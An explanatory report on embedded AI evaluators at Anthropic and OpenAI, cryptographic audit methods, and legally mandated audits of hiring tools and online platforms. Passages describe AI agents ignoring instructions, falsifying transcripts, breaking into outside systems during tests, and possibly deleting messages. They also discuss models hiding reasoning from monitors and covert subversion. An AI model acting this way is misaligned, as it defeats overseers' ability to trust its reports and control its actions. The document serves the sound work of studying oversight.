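Six METR employees have office space and company computers at Anthropic. With three exceptions, Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

METR's access excludes a model's architecture (the design of the calculations that turn its input into its output), and this could affect METR's conclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Suppose a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in its activations and less in the text it writes before answering.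 Monitors that read the text would catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might trust those monitors too much.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms give METR more freedom than Anthropic seems to have wanted at first. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access.

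How much the new terms help readers depends on what the redaction categories cover. In METR's separate study of research speed, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic describes training and computing information as commercially sensitive. If that is one of the fixed categories, Anthropic could remove much of the same evidence again.

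METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, which makes the omissions easier to see. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic's agreements also keep the six evaluators' material from the rest of METR, including colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it prevents most of METR's experts from checking the team's conclusions against the evidence.

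METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those on the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's stated policy does not let developers remove bad results, but that offers little protection if the developer can block publication of the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review.

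### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, almost a month before METR's team began. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose their flaws and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, so that they can follow decisions about a model and verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. But in mid-October METR was the only evaluator with such access, and Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage.

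Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety, so it is hard to tell how much will go towards examining Anthropic. Even a tenth of one company's share would be $20 million a year. For comparison, METR announced in August that over the previous six months it had raised about $71 million in commitments for all its work.

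Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, although it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They asked that evaluators meet at least three conditions:

- No frontier developer owns or governs them.
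- They have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers.
- They accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture seems to fail the second condition. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A damaging report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own business as well as Anthropic's. A fixed fee meets the third condition because it doesn't depend on the findings, but the next contract may depend on them, which was part of the problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors.

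METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's three conditions cover ownership and money, but not friendships or the hope of a job at the company. They also don't prevent a developer from choosing an evaluator it expects to be sympathetic.

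### OpenAI's four projects

OpenAI's first embedded assessments concern the alignment of its models, meaning whether they follow their developers' intentions, and the safeguards on them during training and internal use. Each evaluator has a different task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.
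- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, will study the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

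OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The scope of a second METR project, on monitoring, has not yet been agreed. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, covering how test results inform decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's work is closer to technical assistance than to review, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the project to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

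Apollo's project comes closest to verification because it starts from four claims that could be false: training did not give models an incentive for subversion, strong tests don't elicit subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because if models can hide their reasoning, finding no attempts is weak evidence that there were none.

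Apollo's conclusions would also depend on how terms such as "internal use" are defined. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored their instructions and falsified parts of their transcripts during a capability test. If "internal use" covered only models doing OpenAI's ordinary work, Apollo could leave out that behaviour and still confirm that models had never attempted subversion during internal use.

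### When Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for two days. Apollo could publish this if the logs confirmed it. If there were no logs and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and say it couldn't vouch for the monitoring during that period, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account.

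Such a rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken, and they may speak more freely if they know an evaluator won't publish a casual remark. A formal statement also gives the company a reason to check its facts.

A refusal to attest is hard to interpret. Suppose Apollo requests 20 attestations, four of which would reveal something damaging. If OpenAI refuses those four, and its lawyers also refuse four harmless ones out of caution, half of the refusals hide something damaging and readers can't tell which. OpenAI could make refusals more informative by attesting to every true statement unless it gave a specific reason not to.

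A request for attestation can also expose the person who spoke to the evaluator. If only three people knew that the monitoring system was off, OpenAI would know that one of them had probably talked. Apollo could protect its source by first looking for the same information in documents, but sometimes no document will contain it.

### Three dismissals in October

The risk of exposure may have seemed greater to OpenAI's staff after October, when the company fired three safety researchers. A spokesperson said they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", CNBC reported. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, according to Mowshowitz.

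Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

Both accounts could be partly right. Someone can break a rule about confidential information while trying to help an evaluator, and it is hard to judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Even if OpenAI was justified, employees who don't know what they may share have reason to say less. Anthropic's rule is easier for its staff to follow, because they can treat the METR team as colleagues except in a few named categories.

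### Do the pilots meet Altman's pledge?

In his last week at OpenAI, Balesni saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why they had to, when Altman had publicly promised continued, employee-like access. "Nobody had a good answer", he wrote. All three dismissed researchers see the November terms as a retreat from that promise, and they warn that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

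Mowshowitz also thinks the pilots fall short. Unlike employees, the evaluators cannot freely read internal chat or approach staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main function of an embedded evaluator. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's project "extremely narrow" but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step.

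OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the accord is vague about access. But meeting the accord doesn't answer the criticism about Altman's pledge, which the pilots do not yet fulfill. OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, so it could still fulfill the pledge later. The planned follow-on with Transluce would be a step toward that, since it would show an outsider how safety tests affect release decisions.

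### How much assurance do the arrangements provide?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. (Brundage also leads AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the paper as its founding framework.)

- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditors have limited access and take much of what the company tells them on trust.
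- Level 2 also examines the organisation around the models. Auditors see more non-public information and check more of the company's statements for themselves.
- Level 3 requires still deeper access over a longer period, and leaves much less to trust.
- Level 4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

The OpenAI pilots are mostly at level 1 on this scale, because they last weeks or months and each covers a limited topic that OpenAI agreed to in advance. Apollo's project has some features of level 2, because Apollo can compare training records, test results and internal use with OpenAI's claims. But where Apollo relies on an attestation, it is still taking OpenAI's word.

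METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to level 2. METR can examine incidents and company practices as well as models, and can compare information from different employees and documents. It may not reach that level in practice, because the exclusion of architecture could prevent it from checking an important claim, and six people may not have time to check many others.

Neither arrangement comes close to level 4. A company could keep a project off the systems that evaluators can search and tell its staff not to mention it. To detect this, evaluators would need evidence that the company doesn't control, such as independent measurements of how much computing power it uses. The levels also don't measure how much the public learns. An evaluator could complete a thorough level 2 audit and then have to redact most of the evidence from its report.

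Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She says there are few checkable claims and no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. More access alone won't solve this, because two embedded evaluators could read the same internal records and reasonably disagree about the danger. She therefore wants more of the evidence to be public, so that readers can argue about the evidence itself instead of having to choose which evaluator to trust.

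### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and question its officers, and their regulator can fine the bank, order it to change its conduct or remove its managers. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to do anything.

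There is good evidence that bank examinations affect conduct. In 1983 a regional regulator of savings institutions in the southern United States moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its supervisory staff left, and examinations became less frequent. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that institutions in the region then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere, and were more likely to fail. Those examiners had legal powers behind them, so an evaluator without such powers may have less effect.

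Results also depend on who sends the examiner. Many American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi reported in 2014 that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, although both applied the same rules. The difference seemed to come partly from state regulators' greater concern for the local economy. AI companies that choose their own evaluators could similarly prefer the more lenient ones, even if every candidate were honest.

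Examiners who work inside a bank for a long time may also adopt its point of view, a problem known as regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review by David Beim, a finance professor, who found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She said it fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. In meetings she secretly recorded, supervisors discussed how hard to press the bank. The recordings were released in 2014.

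The usual precautions include rotating examiners between banks and barring senior examiners from taking a job at a bank for a year after examining it. AI evaluators could adopt the one-year bar fairly easily, but rotation would be harder because there are so few qualified evaluators.

Legal powers don't help much if nobody uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems.

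METR has one advantage over bank examiners, who normally keep their findings and ratings secret. If Anthropic does not act on a warning, METR can tell the public, subject to the agreed redactions. The right to publish matters more to METR than it would to an examiner, because a regulator can make a bank act without telling anyone, while METR has to rely mainly on publicity.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is too favorable to Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed gives a rough idea of what six people can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About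 Twice as Fast* (2026), the study included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. Six people working 46 weeks a year could complete about ten studies of that size, enough to cover several important questions but not everything a frontier developer does in a year.

### Early results

The summary of the July and August trial at OpenAI is the main published result of embedding so far. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no report from the six-person team at Anthropic. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and its study of research speed came from other engagements. Even if both placements at OpenAI began on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in March 2027.

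Tom's Guide reported in October that METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. METR has promised that the report on its embedded work will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. That report should also show how narrow Anthropic's redaction categories are in practice, because METR can tell readers if it thinks Anthropic removed too much.

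## Proving a test result without handing over the model

Readers of METR's reports have to trust its account of evidence they cannot see. For a score on a fixed test, cryptography can replace some of that trust. It can also help when the reviewer and the developer don't trust each other. A developer that gives its weights to a reviewer risks losing a very expensive asset. A reviewer that sends its questions through the developer's interface lets the developer read them, and they may end up in training data, deliberately or accidentally. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

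### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model refuses dangerous requests, and a reviewer has 500 secret requests to try. Each request and its reply total about 1,000 tokens, so the whole test is about 500,000 tokens.

Both sides first compute a hash, a short string that a standard program derives from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the owner to one exact file without revealing its contents.

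The test runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chipmaker builds secret keys into the processor, which uses them to sign statements about the software in the enclave, called hardware attestations. Unlike the attestations Apollo requests from OpenAI, these don't rely on the word of the client's staff.

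1. The developer publishes the hash of the model's weights.
2. The reviewer publishes the hash of a file containing the 500 requests and the marking program. It first adds a long random number to the file, so that the developer can't confirm a guess about the contents by hashing the guess.
3. One side starts the enclave. The hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the loaded software and an encryption key for sending files to this enclave.
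4. Both sides check the signature against the chipmaker's certificate. They also compare the software's hash with one they have computed from its published source code.
5. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, the reviewer does the same with the test, and both send their files.
6. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their hashes, runs the test and marks the replies.
7. The hardware signs a final statement that the model with this hash, on the test with that hash, refused 460 of 500 requests. The enclave publishes the statement and erases everything else.

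Anyone can compare the hashes in the final statement with those published at the start. If the developer had loaded a safer model, or the reviewer had substituted harder requests, the hashes would not match. When the reviewer retires the test, it can publish the file of requests, and readers can confirm that the test used them.

### A prototype on Amazon's cloud

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system of this kind at the University of Cambridge and described it in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with public weights, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

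Amazon's enclaves had little memory and no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. The researchers therefore quantised the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. In their design, an enclave can quantise the model itself and sign a statement linking the full model's hash to the smaller model's. The statement proves that the smaller model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On the general-knowledge test, the quantised model scored 51.4 per cent in the enclave, while the full model scored 58.9 per cent on a GPU. The enclave probably made little difference, since the quantised model scored 48.6 and 52.6 per cent in two runs outside it.

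The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares ordinary processors with the GPU and leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. At these rates, the 500,000-token test above would take about three days and cost $29, instead of 41 minutes and 60 cents. This is affordable for a small model, but the method would be far too slow for a frontier one. Newer GPUs support enclaves themselves, and Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5 per cent for the type they used.

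Everyone involved must trust the hardware's maker, which here was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. However, this increases the risk of a leak, because one faulty enclave could expose the model and the test.

### The pilots with Anthropic and Google

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11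 seconds of this. People spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

The pilot tested the procedure but not whether the two sides would trust it, since neither had put a real secret into the enclave. OpenMined acknowledges this in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which describes a second pilot with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety prompts that no model had processed before, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

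Google announced the pilot on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper qualifies this claim. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude against them, but here the cloud provider was also the client. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also could not meet step 4's requirement to rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get the same hash.

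Some of Google's code for running Gemini also remained hidden from AVERI. In the full design, hidden code may call only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Google's team decided that rewriting Gemini's code to meet this rule would take too much work, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. AVERI therefore had to trust that the hidden code didn't copy its prompts. The pilot gave better protection against accidental leaks than against a developer determined to cheat.

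The published accounts give no scores, so they provide no evidence about Gemini's safety. AVERI's own staff evaluated the replies. When people score replies outside the enclave, the hardware can authenticate the replies but not the scores.

The test would be safer on a neutral host's computer than in the client's own data centre, where the client has physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reported that academic researchers with such access had extracted the secret keys behind Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and that the attack could also compromise Nvidia's.

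A trusted institution can also run the tests without enclaves. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a programme in which some participants submit models and others submit secret test data, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The institute runs the tests and promises that nobody will train on the data. This is simpler than using enclaves, but developers that refuse to give their weights to a reviewer may not want to give them to a government agency either.

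### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, and needs no special hardware. It relies on a calculation often being much less work to check than to do. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C. A reviewer can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. If C is wrong, each check will fail at least half the time, so 20 checks with new random lists will miss the error at most about once in a million cases. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 64 billion multiplications, while the 20 checks take about one billion.

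In this simple version, the reviewer sees the matrices. Zero-knowledge systems run similar random checks on values that the developer has committed to but keeps hidden.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) applies the idea to audits. In its system, ZkAudit, a developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. A reviewer can then send a program, such as one that counts the training examples containing a certain phrase. The developer runs it and returns the answer with a proof that the data and weights used match the published hashes. ZkAudit can't detect whether someone tampered with the data before training. It also reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic normally withholds even from METR's embedded team.

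These proofs take the developer far more computation than running the model, and estimates of how long they take vary widely. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for each token. But the figures for zkLLM in *Sable* (2026) imply that one pass covered about 2,048 tokens, so a developer could wait until the reply was complete and prove it all at once in about 13 minutes.

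Such proofs are becoming less prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called them prohibitive in April. In November, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compared published systems and found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those speeds, the 500,000-token test would take about three hours to five days. The two systems that reported a baseline were 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model without a proof.

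Sable is near the fast end of that range on a model with 32 billion weights, but its proofs don't yet hide the weights. FlashProve, a competing system, does hide them and takes a similar amount of time for each weight the model uses, on a much larger model.

A developer can save far more time by proving less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all of a model's activations, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network. In the same paper's measurements, a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights. But the short proof includes the weights along the path, and checking one path can miss an error elsewhere.

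Zero-knowledge proofs also protect only the developer's secrets. The developer must run the model on the reviewer's questions to produce the proof, so it sees them. If the reviewer withholds the questions until the developer has published the model's hash, the developer can't adapt that model to the test, but it could still train its next model on them. A reviewer that wants to reuse a secret test every year is therefore better off with an enclave. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where people are unwilling to trust hardware and want evidence that others can check again later.

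### What a valid score leaves open

Even if the final statement in the example is genuine and the model did refuse 460 of the 500 requests, the requests may be a poor sample of what criminals would ask, or so artificial that the model recognises them as a test. Keeping them secret makes these faults harder to find, because other experts can't examine the requests until the reviewer retires them.

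The developer may also have tested 27 versions of the model and published only the best result. Schnabl and colleagues' design partly addresses this. Their enclave publishes its encryption key when it starts, before anyone knows the score, so a public log could also serve as a register of tests begun. The log would not show tests run outside enclaves, but a developer that had never seen the secret requests couldn't rehearse this test.

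A hash of the weights covers only part of a product. Many refusals come from separate filters or from hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. If the developer later relaxed a filter, the product would become less safe but the hash would stay the same. The signed statement should therefore cover the filters and instructions too.

### Is the public getting the same model?

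In Schnabl and colleagues' design, users can receive a signed statement with each reply that links the reply to the audited model and its score. To offer this, the developer would have to serve the public from enclaves. Anthropic has researched a related technique, mainly to protect its weights and its users' data. Where developers don't offer such statements, outsiders have to judge from the replies whether they are getting the audited model.

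In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared replies from commercial services with replies from a reference copy of the same model. Their statistical test detected a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time, using about ten replies per prompt. When they tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies measurably different from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Some of these companies may have quantised the model to save money, or used different settings, without meaning to deceive anyone.

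A company that intends to deceive can make detection much harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues analysed providers that quantise a model, randomly divert some requests to a cheaper one, or switch to the genuine model when they recognise a benchmark question. They found that tests using only the text of replies are poor at detecting subtle changes such as quantisation.

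Random diversion also increases the number of queries an auditor needs. If a provider diverts only a tenth of its requests, the average difference from the genuine model is a tenth as large as if it diverted all of them, and detecting it takes roughly 100 times as many queries.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a test catches 77 per cent of model substitutions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest services. If an auditor uses it to check 100 services, two of which have substituted a model, it will flag on average about five honest services and one or two dishonest ones. A flag is therefore weak evidence of fraud by itself, but it is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

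The more recent *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, businesses that resell access to other companies' models. It uses 16 models from ten families to study swaps of one model for another, both within and between families. It also tries to identify the substitute and estimate the share of requests the relay diverts.

To use these methods, an auditor needs replies known to come from the genuine model. Such replies are easy to get for Llama, which anyone can download. With a proprietary model, the auditor can compare a relay with the developer's own service, but may have no independent reference for checking the developer. An enclave test could supply one by releasing, along with the score, the model's replies to a few hundred harmless prompts. The auditor could later send the same prompts to the public service, mixed with ordinary traffic, and compare the replies.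 The developer would have to agree to this in advance, because the replies reveal a little about the model.

### Which audit questions can these tools answer?

These tools work best when both sides can write the question as a program before the audit begins.

| Audit question | What enclaves or proofs can establish | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did this model get this score? | The score, if the software and hardware are sound | Agreement on how to mark replies |
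| Did the training data include certain material? | Whether it is in the dataset the developer committed to | Records showing that the dataset is complete |
| How many versions did the developer test? | The number of logged enclave tests | Internal logs and compute accounting |
| Is the test a good measure of danger? | Nothing | Expert judgement and other tests |
| Did managers ignore a warning? | Nothing | Documents and private interviews |

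In *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, OpenMined describes testing whether an evaluator could look for dangerous biological knowledge in a model's training data without being able to read the data directly.

Enclaves suit open-ended investigations less well, because an auditor searching for a hidden fault chooses each experiment after seeing the last result. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, approving and running 100 experiments would take almost 47 hours of joint calls. The developer would also learn from each request what the auditor suspected. Requiring fewer approvals would save time, but a program that can freely inspect a model's internals could copy them into its results.

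Hashes could still make records more reliable. If a developer published a hash of its activity logs every hour, investigators could later detect whether anyone had altered or deleted entries in those logs. At OpenAI, this could have shown whether agents deleted messages from their board after a hash was published. It would not have exposed the commands that agents falsified as the system recorded them, because the hash would have included the false entries.

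## Audits required by law: hiring tools, online platforms and frontier AI

A developer can refuse to run its model in an enclave or to publish hashes of its logs, but a law can make some kind of audit compulsory. It can also set terms that reviewers otherwise negotiate in each contract: who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, what the public can read, and who acts on a bad result. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first compulsory audits in 2024. Both laws have been in force long enough to show where such audits fail, and those failures are relevant to the newer laws on frontier AI.

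### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. An employer in the city may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor's main task is to calculate the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 48 of 240 women. The rates are 0.30 and 0.20, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the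 tool, though rejected applicants might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

Chance can change the ratio a lot when groups are small. If a tool selects 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The city's rules specify what auditors must report, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

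The employer, or the company that sells it the software, chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial stake in either company. But an employer that dislikes an auditor's report can hire a different auditor the next year, as Gujarat's polluting plants could.

### Why a missing audit proved nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

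Nobody could tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law by not posting an audit. An employer needs an audit only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the software's output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a person. An employer whose recruiters give equal weight to an interview can conclude that its tool isn't covered, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

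If 100 of the 391 employers used covered tools, including the 18 that posted audits, then 82 of the 373 employers that posted none, or 22 per cent, would be violating the law. If 200 used covered tools, the share would be 49 per cent. The public record would look the same in both cases. Dye's model of disclosure has the same ambiguity, but here the employer also decides whether it should have a result to disclose.

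An employer can even make that decision after seeing the audit. Nearly all the published reports that Wright and colleagues found showed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair. Employers with worse results may also have stopped using their tools, which would be a success for the law, or kept them and decided that the law didn't apply.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for finding violations. New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined its work between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that his audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of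 possible non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Public complaints help little in these cases, because a rejected candidate seldom knows that software was involved unless the employer has posted the notice. An employer that ignores the law entirely is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that follows part of it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so they could add up if the city imposed them.

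### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it much clearer which companies must be audited. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and publishes the list. Readers could therefore see that reports for the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX were missing when the second round of audit reports came out in late 2025, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes.

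Article 37 of the Act requires each designated platform to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, accept a fee that depends on the result, or have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer its questions. The legal scholar Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the Act's most significant innovations, because critics had long regarded platforms' own transparency reports as public relations.

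An auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to report what it has done about them, or explain why it rejected any of them and what it will do instead. It must send the audit report to the Commission and its national regulator and publish it within three months of completing that response, according to EU Reporter. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the regulators receive the full report.

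### What the platform audits left out

In the first round of audits, 18 of 19 platforms received negative reports, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Wikipedia was the exception. In the second round, 19 platforms received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the video-chat site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

These totals make the platforms look worse than they were, because a platform that fails a single obligation gets a negative overall opinion. When KPMG (2026) counted each obligation separately, 11 per cent of opinions were negative in the first round and 6 per cent in the second. If an auditor checked 30 obligations, and each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative opinion, 84 per cent of platforms would fail at least one.

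KPMG calls the change a steady improvement, but this is hard to confirm. The second round added four platforms. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also found that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks themselves, so a better score might reflect an easier benchmark. (KPMG publishes *Compact* and is one of the accounting firms that sell these audits.)

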